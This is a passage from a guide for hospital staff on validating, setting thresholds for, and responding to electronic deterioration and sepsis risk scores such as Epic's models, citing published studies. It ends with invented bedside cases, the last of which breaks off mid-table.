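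A hospital's records sometimes limit which outcomes it can use to check a score. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) tested Epic's deterioration index at eight Minnesota hospitals, three of them rural. Epic had trained the index to predict calls to the rapid response team, among other events, but the hospitals' record system did not capture those calls in a usable form. The researchers therefore counted mechanical ventilation, transfer to intensive care and death. They excluded predictions made in operating areas, where ventilation is usually planned, and in intensive care, where patients had already deteriorated. They also excluded deterioration after an order for comfort care.

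The Minnesota hospitals had switched the index on silently in 2020, and the study used its predictions from January to May 2021. Running the formula over old records would be faster, but those records contain corrections and late entries that the software would not have had at the time. A live silent run therefore shows more accurately what nurses would see.

The run has to last long enough to include many patients who deteriorate, since patients who stay well add little information about sensitivity. If a score flags 24 of 40 patients who deteriorate, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. With 240 of 400, the range narrows to about 55% to 65%. If 2% of patients deteriorate, a hospital needs around 20,000 admissions to see 400 cases. A small hospital can't wait that long and would do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals,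 while still checking its own for obvious problems.

A hospital that adjusts a formula to its own patients still needs to test it. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to adapt its second sepsis model. Mass General Brigham adapted the model using about 250,000 visits from 2023, then tested it on visits from 2024.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

Software that recalculates every 15 minutes produces 96 predictions a day for each patient. An analyst can judge the score by patient, taking the highest value before the event or discharge and noting whether the event occurred. Or the analyst can judge each prediction separately, noting whether the event followed within, say, 12 hours. The two methods can give very different results, and reports don't always identify the method used.

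In Minnesota, the AUROC was 0.76 by prediction and 0.69 by hospital stay. Byrd and colleagues also report that Epic first published an average of 0.80 for the index, calculated by stay, then switched in late 2022 to calculating it by prediction, which gave 0.71. Epic's reason was that the new method better reflects what clinicians experience. A hospital's own result by stay can't be compared directly with Epic's newer figure, because the two are calculated differently.

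PPV changes even more. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second sepsis model at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% to 4% of the individual predictions above the same threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. The per-patient figure suits a decision such as putting someone on a watch list. The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse will experience when an alert calls her to a patient immediately, although a hospital can stop the software from repeating an alert.

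To check calibration, the analyst sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and compares each band's average prediction with the share of its patients who had the event. The Minnesota team found that Epic's index consistently overestimated risk. Dutta and colleagues note that a sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. For scores like these, the hospital should give nurses a short table showing the share of its own patients in each band who went on to have the event.

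### The original Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model before anyone outside the company had tested it, and it proved less accurate than Epic had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Sepsis occurred in 7% of these hospitalizations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis.

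MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, a common misreading of an AUROC of 0.63. At that threshold, the model classified about 80% of patients correctly. The article also reported, more usefully, that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all inpatients and that the study's first author thought it offered only minimal benefit over usual practice.

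Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it relied on billing codes to define sepsis. Hospitals assign those codes for payment, and they are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. A model can predict which patients will end up with a sepsis code without giving nurses any useful warning.

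A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters found that the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12%, had the worst results. This is probably because many very sick patients have a fast pulse, abnormal blood tests and low blood pressure whether or not they have sepsis.

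The most damaging result came from testing only the predictions made before treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Kamran and colleagues in which this restriction lowered the original model's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, meaning that it ranked patients slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, a doctor might take blood cultures and start antibiotics three hours before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. If the score rises after the antibiotics go into the chart, a careless test counts that as an early warning, even though the rise only reflected the doctor's suspicion.

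*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside tests of this model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Most of that spread reflects different definitions, patients and starting points, so someone could find a published number to support either a favorable or an unfavorable judgment of the model.

### The second version, and Duke's Sepsis Watch

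Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated both versions for the same patients, and the newer one did better at all four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. This appears to be the independent validation that Epic mentioned in its reply to the meta-analysis. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score at which each would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

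| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The system with the best AUROC didn't have the best PPV, because sepsis was less common among its patients. The second row shows that a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

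Epic advises ignoring the model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Nurses there would still have had to care for those patients without a reliable score. Counting them as misses lowers Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

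The Boston test was silent, so the scores could not have changed anyone's treatment. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a PPV of 11%. The original model in Michigan flagged a similar share of patients, with a similar PPV, but caught only a third of cases. The two tests can't be compared exactly because they used different definitions of sepsis and different patients, but the improvement in sensitivity is large enough to take seriously.

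A ward nurse should still be careful with the headline AUROC of 0.89. In two-thirds of the Boston visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with septic shock. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are more like the ones she will see. To catch 69% of sepsis cases in that group, the model had to flag 36% of the patients.

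The newer model's performance also fell less when the researchers removed predictions made after staff had acted. In Boston, keeping only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. Keeping only those made before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered it to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before staff recognized sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that fall.

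Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University's health system, seems to perform much more consistently across sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency sites at Summa Health, a community health system, and found AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can move to a new health system without the sharp drop in performance that Epic's original model had at some hospitals.

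The Summa test doesn't show that Sepsis Watch would beat Epic's second version on a ward, because it covered only emergency departments. Epic's newer model also did best in emergency departments, with an AUROC of 0.90 in Boston. Averaged across all possible thresholds, the PPV of Sepsis Watch was 18% to 25%, and that of Epic's newer model in Boston was 24%. Duke researchers also took part in the study of Sepsis Watch, their own institution's model. A hospital choosing between the two would have to run both silently on the same patients.

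### Results by ward and by group of patients

A single figure for the whole hospital can hide a ward where the score hardly works. In Boston, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sicker patients have more similar scores, so they are harder to rank by risk. The hospital may decide to use the score only in some units.

A hospital also needs to check the score within groups of patients, and the Minnesota study shows how to do this and how it can mislead. Byrd and colleagues divided the index's result in each group by its result in a reference group, so a ratio of 1.00 means the index performed equally in both.

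| Group | Compared with | Sensitivity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | White | 0.64 |
| Black | White | 1.21 |
| Under 60 | 60 or older | 0.56 |
| Did not disclose ethnicity | Disclosed, not Hispanic | 0.76 |

Among patients who deteriorated, those under 60 were about half as likely as older patients to have been flagged by the index. Flagged younger patients, however, were 1.56 times as likely to deteriorate as flagged older patients (the PPV ratio). This is expected when a score adds risk for age, because a younger patient has to be sicker to reach the same threshold. With such a score, a low result for a 35-year-old should reassure a nurse less than the same result for an 80-year-old.

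The study then added the ratios for sensitivity, PPV and AUROC into one total for each group. This is a poor way to look for danger because a high PPV can outweigh a low sensitivity. That happened for patients under 60, whose total looks better than the older group's even though the index missed a far larger share of the younger patients who deteriorated. A hospital should look at sensitivity by itself, since an unflagged patient might go unchecked.

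The figure for American Indian and Alaska Native patients is based on 247 hospital stays, 33 of them with deterioration. It could be partly due to chance, and the researchers call their subgroup results exploratory. It is sensible to collect more data and warn staff in the meantime, because waiting for certainty would leave these patients at risk. A similar audit at the four health systems that tested the second sepsis model found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity, apart from those caused by different sepsis rates.

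None of these studies reports results by language. A hospital should still check its own results by language, because new confusion is harder to recognize when the patient and nurse don't share one, and new confusion alone adds 3 points to NEWS2. If staff tend to chart these confused patients as alert, any score that uses that entry will be too low.

### Comparing the score with NEWS and with the staff

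A score with an AUROC of about 0.80 can still do worse than a free point score on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 comparison mentioned earlier, tested six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between 2019 and 2023. eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.895, and the free point scores NEWS2 (0.831) and NEWS (0.829) both did better than Epic's index (0.808). The versions tested are now several years old, so the ranking is partly out of date, but the method is still a good one to copy.

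The researchers used a NEWS score of 5 as the standard, found the threshold at which each of the other scores had about the same sensitivity, and then counted alerts. Of the patients in the study, 16,693 deteriorated.

| Score and threshold | Patients flagged | Deteriorating patients caught |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| eCARTv5, 94 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| Epic's index, 41 | 121,471 | 13,685 |

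eCARTv5 caught nearly as many deteriorating patients as NEWS while flagging about 41,500 fewer people. Epic's index flagged more people than NEWS and caught fewer. For a hospital that already uses NEWS, these counts answer the practical question of whether the new software would spare nurses any work or find anyone extra.

The comparison has weaknesses. Two of the researchers hold a patent on eCART, and one has a stake in the company AgileMD. The hospitals calculated Epic's index live, while the researchers calculated eCARTv5 and NEWS afterwards, which may have favoured those two. In two earlier studies at other universities, Epic's index appeared to do better than NEWS. Those studies defined deterioration differently, which is another reason for a hospital to run the comparison itself.

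A hospital can compare the score with current practice by checking whether it flags patients before staff notice them. Wong, Currey and colleagues used the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis. When the model was right, it typically flagged the patient 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. This lead probably overstates the benefit on a ward, because a nurse may have been worried, and may have called the doctor, well before any order appeared in the record. During a silent run, a hospital could ask nurses to note when they first became concerned about a patient, and compare that with the time of the alert.

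### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

Once staff can see a score, their response to it changes its measured accuracy. Suppose an alert brings a doctor to Mrs Hall, who gets fluids and different antibiotics and recovers on the ward. Because she never goes to intensive care, the analyst records the alert as a false alarm, even though it may have led to the treatment that kept her out.

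The effect can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the score flagged 120, of whom 24 deteriorated. Suppose staff see the alerts and prevent half of those 24 events.

| | Score hidden | Score shown, half of the flagged events prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 24 | 12 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 96 | 108 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 16 | 16 |
| PPV | 20% | 10% |
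| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

Both measures have fallen even though the formula hasn't changed and patients are better off. If staff prevented all 24 events, the PPV would be zero. Retraining the formula on these records would make matters worse, because the new formula would give patients like Mrs Hall a lower risk, since they tend to do well in the records.

Stanford staff hold a short meeting when a patient's score on Epic's index reaches 65. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* cites a small study there in which patients who crossed that threshold appeared less likely to need an escalation of care than patients who did not. If the index has any value and staff had ignored it, the patients who crossed the threshold should have been more likely to need one. Early treatment is a reasonable explanation, although in a small study the result could also be due to chance.

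Showing staff the score can also make it look more accurate than it is. If a rapid response call counts as an event, and staff call the team because the score is high, the score helps cause the event it predicted. The safest measure of accuracy therefore comes from the silent run, using events that depend as little as possible on whether staff saw the score.

The Minnesota study suggests that rescues are unlikely to explain every false alarm. Its researchers read the records of a sample of patients who had deteriorated and judged 39 of 43 events either clearly not preventable or unlikely to have been. The sample was small and came from one health system, and other reviewers might have judged more of the events preventable. But if staff could prevent only a tenth of the flagged events in the example above, the PPV would fall from 20% to about 18%. A hospital whose PPV drops from 20% to 10%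 after launch should therefore look for a cause other than rescues.

A nurse can read the charts for a random sample of alerts that no event followed. If staff gave fluids, changed a medicine or moved the patient closer to the nurses' station within an hour or two, the alert may have helped. If nobody did anything and the patient was fine, it was a false alarm. The hospital can also check the total number of events. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested a model that staff were already using, so they compared sepsis rates with those from before the launch. The rates had not changed, which suggests that the alerts had not altered how often staff ordered the tests and treatments that define a case.

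### Testing again

A score that passed its test can later perform worse even if its formula stays the same, which statisticians call drift. The hospital might open a cancer unit, take over a smaller hospital with healthier patients, or change the laboratory method behind one of the inputs. Respiratory infections might fill the wards in winter. Each of these changes the mix of patients or the meaning of the data, and the nine-hospital sepsis study shows how much the mix can affect a score's performance.

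Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week for five and a half months and found no drift. That is reassuring for a model trained on local patients the year before, but the period was short and did not include a winter. A hospital can keep a similar weekly chart after launch, as long as its readers remember that treatment then affects the figures.

A hospital can spot some problems without outcome data. If the share of patients flagged doubles in a week, or one input is suddenly missing from half the charts, something has probably changed in the software or the record. When the vendor installs a new version, the hospital should treat it as a new score and run it alongside the old one without showing its results to care staff. If the two versions disagree about many patients, a nurse should examine some of those patients before the hospital switches.

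## Setting the threshold and deciding who is alerted

Local validation shows how a score performs at every possible threshold, and the hospital then has to pick one. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate, but it also gives staff more false alarms to respond to. No threshold eliminates both missed patients and false alarms, because some patients who stay well score higher than some who deteriorate.

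### The cost in nurses' time

Suppose a hospital has 300 inpatients, 6 of whom will deteriorate within a day. Each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, enough time to open the chart, walk to the bed and repeat a reading or two. The fractions in the table are averages over many days.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 85% | 96% |
| Deteriorating patients flagged | 4.8 | 3 |
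| Deteriorating patients missed | 1.2 | 3 |
| False alarms | 44 | 12 |
| Alerts a day | 49 | 15 |
| PPV | 10% | 20% |
| Nursing time a day | 8 hours | 2.5 hours |

Threshold A catches 1.8 more patients a day than B but produces 34 more alerts. That is about 19 alerts, or a little over three hours of nursing, for each extra patient. Only about 5% of the extra alerts are correct. A's PPV of 10% overstates the benefit of choosing A over B because it includes the patients B would also catch.

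The three hours spent to get an early warning come out of other patients' care. Whether the warning is worth that time depends on what would happen without it. If nurses usually notice such patients within the hour, the extra alerts help very little. They could help a lot at night, when some patients go many hours between checks.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score* gives similar figures for a real 24-bed ward. It compares an alarm threshold of 5 on a score for frail older patients with the same threshold plus an alarm whenever any single vital sign scores 3. Over ten days, the extra rule would catch about one more event and raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

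A threshold that sounds sensible can miss most deteriorations. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system whose developers had set the threshold at 0.72 on a calibrated score, which meant a 72% risk of deterioration within twelve hours. Hardly any patient is ever at that much risk, so only 621 of 160,748 time windows reached the threshold, and the system caught 13% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated. The developers later derived a threshold of about 0.15 from the data.

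### Alert fatigue

People who get many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, a pattern called alert fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from intensive care monitors that sound when a reading crosses a limit. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, nurses reported spending a median of 20 minutes per patient per shift on unnecessary alarms.

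Those figures don't carry over directly to risk scores, which raise far fewer alerts. But nurses can also stop trusting an alert they seldom get. If each nurse in the example has five patients and works twelve-hour shifts, she gets an alert every two or three shifts at threshold A, and a correct one about every 25 shifts, so she may handle nine false alarms before her first correct alert.

Fatigue can reverse the choice between the two thresholds. If nurses properly follow up only a random half of A's alerts, they catch 2.4 of the 6 patients, fewer than the 3 they would catch by following up every alert at B. On those assumptions, A catches more patients only while staff follow up more than about 63% of its alerts.

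Before lowering the limit on its oxygen alarms, a team at UCSF Health in San Francisco measured how much the change would delay detection. *Beyond the beeps*, UCSF's own account in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the monitors sounded 58 times per patient per day. Lowering the limit from 92% to 88% removed 70% of the alarms and delayed detection by only 11 seconds. A hospital can do the same check for a risk score by using data from its silent run to compare when each deteriorating patient reached the lower and higher thresholds. The delay could be minutes or many hours, and some patients will never reach the higher threshold.

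### The Mayo Clinic model that Roche advertises

Some vendors promise models that give far fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. One such model, built on Mayo Clinic records, appears in a marketplace run by the health care company Roche. Romero-Brufau, Smunyahirun and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Vital Signs—Only Machine Learning Model for Acute Inpatient Deterioration*. It uses breathing rate, heart rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, age, sex and how often staff took the readings to predict a rapid response call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

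The researchers tested the risk score on the past records of 30,095 patients whose data they had kept out of training. At a sensitivity of 73%, the PPV was 30%, with 0.17 alerts per patient per day, or about 51 alerts a day in a hospital with 300 inpatients. The PPV differed widely between sites.

| Mayo site | Stays with deterioration | AUROC | PPV at 73% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rochester | 13% | 0.92 | 55% |
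| Arizona | 17% | 0.86 | 32% |
| Mayo Clinic Health System (16 smaller hospitals) | 7% | 0.79 | 13% |
| Florida | 6% | 0.83 | 9% |

Low event rates help explain the poor PPV at the last two sites, but Arizona had more deterioration than Rochester and still did worse. The researchers also point to differences in age and in how often each site takes readings.

An ordinary ward should expect a PPV below 30%. The study kept only about one stay in six, partly because it dropped stays with more than six hours between readings. The remaining patients were closely watched and often sick. Their event rate works out to about 21 events a day per 300 patients, compared with 6 in the example above. With the model's overall sensitivity and specificity, the example hospital would get about 41 alerts a day with a PPV of about 11%, much like threshold A.

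The model's alerts may also repeat what nurses already know. Rapid response calls made up 98% of the events, and staff often make those calls because they are worried. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that worried nurses also take readings more often, and that the frequency of readings is one of the model's inputs.

Four of the six authors work for Respiree, the company that sells the system with its own chest sensor. Roche, which hosts the product page, advertises true-positive alerts "jumping from 1% to 55%". The 55% comes from the best site, and the study reported 8% for Epic's index. The model may still prove useful, but the researchers leave testing it in live care to future work, so a hospital should run it silently before relying on either figure.

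### A number in the chart or an interruption

The software can display a score in the patient list or interrupt a nurse with a message. Displaying the score disturbs nobody, but it works only if somebody looks at the list. Interruptions make errors in other work more likely, so the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises sending an alarm only when it is important enough to justify the distraction.

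*Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* offers some support for alerts that interrupt staff. A hospital put an automated version of NEWS on a dashboard and later added an alarm, text messages and a place in the handover notes. Resuscitations and transfers to intensive care fell significantly after these additions. Because the hospital introduced them together, a before-and-after study can't show which of them helped, nor can it rule out the effect of some other change. A trial of suicide-risk alerts, covered below with self-harm scores, directly compared alerts that interrupt with alerts that don't.

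A hospital can also use both thresholds. Patients who score between A and B could go on a list for the ward's next safety meeting, while a score above B would trigger an immediate message. The messages would interrupt staff 15 times a day, and the other 34 patients would still be on the list.

The display affects how clinicians interpret the score. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed prototype screens to seven physicians and eight nurses and interviewed them. Clinicians wanted to see the trend as well as the number. One physician said a score that had risen from 1.8 to 3.0 would get attention, while a high score that was falling probably would not. That is a reasonable way to sort a long list, but it can go wrong, as with Mrs Hall, whose score fell because somebody had charted her as breathing room air.

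In interviews, one physician warned against a new colour scheme because clinicians under stress won't stop to relearn what red means. Some interviewees wanted to see which factors had raised the score, because they can treat some of them, such as low potassium, but not others, such as old age. One described a doctor who discharged a patient with an excellent oxygen reading without knowing that the patient was on extra oxygen. The interviews recorded preferences and didn't test whether anyone read the displays more accurately. Still, showing the trend, the age of each reading and any extra oxygen takes little effort.

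Nurses waste time answering alerts that give no reason. At UC Davis Health, nurses on a bone marrow transplant unit tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, the nurse Melissa Beebe says the sensor's alerts were vague and that checking them often revealed nothing useful. The hospital stopped using it after about a year, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

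### Who gets the alert

| Who is alerted | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Knows the patient and can examine her | May be busy with someone else |
| Charge nurse, who runs the shift | Sees the whole ward and can move staff | May not have examined the patient |
| Remote nurse | Can dismiss some false alarms without disturbing the ward | Has to trust the chart, and adds a step |
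| Rapid response team | Brings critical-care skills quickly | Is small, so false alarms soon use up its time |

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, sends alerts to a remote nurse first. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* reports that Kaiser's Northern California hospitals took the scores off frontline clinicians' dashboards. The remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse. That nurse then works out the next steps with the bedside team, according to AHRQ.

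Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the system during its staged rollout across the hospitals. According to Kaiser Permanente's summary, mortality was 16% lower among 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold with the system running than among 28,462 who reached it without the system. The study evaluated the arrangement as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the remote nurses.

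Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He said hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its tools, and that care teams still make the decisions.

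Mitchell's figure is one person's estimate, and he may be counting alerts as false when they came hours before any visible change. If he is right, half is a good result for this field, where nine in ten alerts can be false. Remote screening could produce a similar figure. In the example, a remote nurse who dismissed 30 of threshold A's 44 false alarms, and no true ones, would pass on 19 alerts, a quarter of them correct. His complaint about the checks would still stand, because each one takes a nurse away from a patient known to be sick.

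The first person to screen an alert isn't always a nurse. Fortune (2024) describes a technician who monitored 446 patients and checked the record for an easy explanation before deciding whether to contact the floor. If she dismissed an alert, no nurse would review it.

When alerts go to a charge nurse, the risk is different, because the charge nurse may order treatment in response to them. Scientific American describes a charge nurse in Nevada who ordered intravenous fluids for a woman because of a sepsis alert. Adam Hart, the nurse at the bedside, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, since her failing kidneys might not have handled the fluid. A physician chose another treatment. The charge nurse should make sure somebody examines the patient, and the alert shouldn't determine the treatment.

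How well the alerted nurse knows the patient also matters. In *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec*, a home-care nurse who received alerts about colleagues' patients said, "I just did the bare minimum."

For the most urgent alerts, the delay in relaying a message may outweigh all this. St. Luke's, a Pennsylvania health system, sends scores above 60 on Epic's index to a remote nurse, but the software can also alert the care team or rapid response unit directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026) describes a nurse there who noticed a patient's fast heart rate. Before she could open the chart, a critical care doctor arrived in response to an alert about falling oxygen. A sensible arrangement would give the remote nurse a few minutes to screen an ordinary alert, then send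 it to the ward automatically if she hasn't answered.

### Repeat alerts and quiet periods

A patient whose score stays high can trigger an alert at every recalculation. Many systems therefore impose a quiet period after each alert, during which the same patient can't trigger another. The system with the 0.72 threshold produced about a tenth as many alerts when its developers replayed their data with one alert per episode.

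Counting flagged patients understates the burden on nurses, because one patient can trigger many alerts. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned score with an older rule-based tool in a children's intensive care unit. With both set to catch 38% of events, the older tool flagged 9.4 admissions for each correct one and the new score flagged 6.0. The difference in alerts was larger, with the older tool raising more than three times as many per patient per day. A hospital should ask vendors for the number of alerts per patient per day and the quiet period they assumed, meaning how long repeat alerts are suppressed after the first.

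A quiet period can also suppress an important alert. Suppose Mrs Hall triggers an alert at eight in the morning and her nurse finds her comfortable. With a 24-hour quiet period, the software won't send another alert if Mrs Hall gets worse at three in the afternoon. Repeated alerts can also be informative. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, patients who later moved to intensive care had triggered more alerts than those who went home normally, although only 38 patients in the study deteriorated. It is better for the software to end the quiet period early if the score rises by a further set amount, and to show the nurse how many alerts it has held back.

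Staff tired of false alarms will eventually ask for a higher threshold or a longer quiet period. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* advises that hospitals govern and document such changes, keep them reversible, and include bedside nurses in the reviews that lead to them. In the example, moving from A to B would save more than five hours of nursing time a day and leave 1.8 more deteriorating patients unflagged. The record should show both figures and who accepted them.

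## Reviewing a deterioration score at the bedside

A nurse who receives an alert has a few minutes to decide whether the patient needs help now, closer watching or no change. She may also have to judge a low score that a colleague wants to rely on. The steps are the same for both:

1. See the patient.
2. Repeat any measurement that doesn't fit how the patient looks.
3. Find out which entries moved the score and whether they are current.
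4. Ask what the chart lacks, such as the patient's appearance, new confusion, the family's concerns and any limits on treatment.
5. Decide whether to escalate, watch more closely or override the score, and record why.
6. Set a time to look again.

If the patient is struggling to breathe or hard to wake, the nurse calls for help immediately and finishes the review later.

Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, describe a similar procedure for Epic's deterioration index at Stanford Hospital. Whoever gets the alert first examines the patient and judges whether the alert is accurate and relevant. The nurse and physician do this separately, then meet. They agree on the likely reason for any deterioration and check vital signs, breathing, intravenous access and resuscitation status. They also decide on any changes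 in care and what to do if the patient keeps getting worse, and record all this in the chart.

### Carrying out the steps

Looking at the patient first takes less than a minute, and the nurse then knows how much time she has for the rest of the review. If she starts with the screen, she may check the patient only for what she has just read.

Staff often estimate the breathing rate, so the nurse should check it with particular care by counting breaths for a full minute. A cold hand can make the oxygen reading from a finger probe inaccurate. The probe can also read too high, more often in people with darker skin, so a normal reading doesn't rule out low oxygen in someone who looks short of breath.

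The nurse can find the entries behind a NEWS2 score by redoing the sum. For a learned score, she opens the list of main factors if the software has one, and otherwise compares the latest entries with the previous set. The list helps her find errors, but it isn't a diagnosis. She should also check when staff took each reading, because the sickest patients can have the oldest data. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that staff may chart vital signs later and later as a shift gets busier.

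Some warning signs rarely appear in the chart in a form that a score can use. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) give examples in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*: a patient who grows paler as she needs slightly more oxygen, or one whose blood pressure takes longer to recover after staff turn her. A relative may notice confusion that a nurse who first met the patient that morning would miss. Treatment limits can also change the nurse's response. A patient who has refused intensive care still needs a prompt assessment if she gets worse, but the nurse may ask for different help, such as relief of breathlessness.

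| What the nurse finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| The patient looks or feels worse, whatever the score | Escalates |
| The patient looks well, but repeated readings confirm the high score | Tells the physician, checks more often and agrees on what would prompt another call |
| The patient looks well, and a wrong entry caused the high score | Corrects the entry, looks at the new score and overrides the alert if nothing else explains it |
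| The patient looks well, the score is low and the entries are current | Keeps to the present schedule |

A nurse can't override every score alone. If the corrected readings still add up to 5 or more on NEWS2, she has to tell the medical team.

The last step is easy to skip when the patient looks well. At Stanford, each alert comes with a message that the patient has a 1 in 5 chance of needing the rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. Most flagged patients will be fine, and the others may still look well when the nurse arrives. A patient's comfort at two in the afternoon is therefore only weak evidence that they will be well that evening. The software may not remind the nurse, either. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system with a six-hour quiet period after each notification.

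### A high score caused by a wrong reading

Mr Doyle, an invented patient, is 61 and had a knee replacement yesterday. At 2.15 pm his learned score jumps from 34 to 68, above his hospital's threshold of 65. His nurse finds him sitting up, finishing his lunch and talking in full sentences. The screen lists breathing rate as the main factor, followed by pulse. An assistant charted 41 breaths a minute at 2.05, but a man breathing that fast could hardly talk in full sentences. The nurse counts for a full minute and gets 14, so the assistant probably swapped the digits.

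The nurse also rechecks Mr Doyle's pulse, which the chart records as 102, up from 84 in the morning. It is still 102. Once she has corrected the breathing rate, the score falls to 45, which is below the threshold but still higher than his earlier score. After surgery, a faster pulse can mean pain, bleeding, infection or a blood clot. He says his knee hurts, and he missed his midday painkiller because he was with the physiotherapist. His dressing is dry, and his leg is no more swollen than it was this morning.

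The nurse gives him the painkiller and overrides the alert. She notes the incorrect entry, the new count and her explanation for the pulse, and plans to check the pulse again at 3.30. By then it is 86. If it had stayed above 100 after the pain eased, pain would not have explained it, and she would have called the physician.

### A low score in a patient who worries the nurse

Mrs Abbott, another invented patient, is 73 and had bowel surgery two days ago. Her NEWS2 total is 0, the lowest possible, and her learned score is in its lowest band.

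| Measurement | Reading | NEWS2 points | What else the nurse knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 | 0 | 14 this morning |
| Oxygen saturation, no extra oxygen | 96% | 0 | 98% this morning |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 114 | 0 | Usually about 155 |
| Pulse per minute | 88 | 0 | She takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | She answers correctly, but slowly |
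| Temperature (°C) | 36.3 | 0 | Her hands are cold and clammy |

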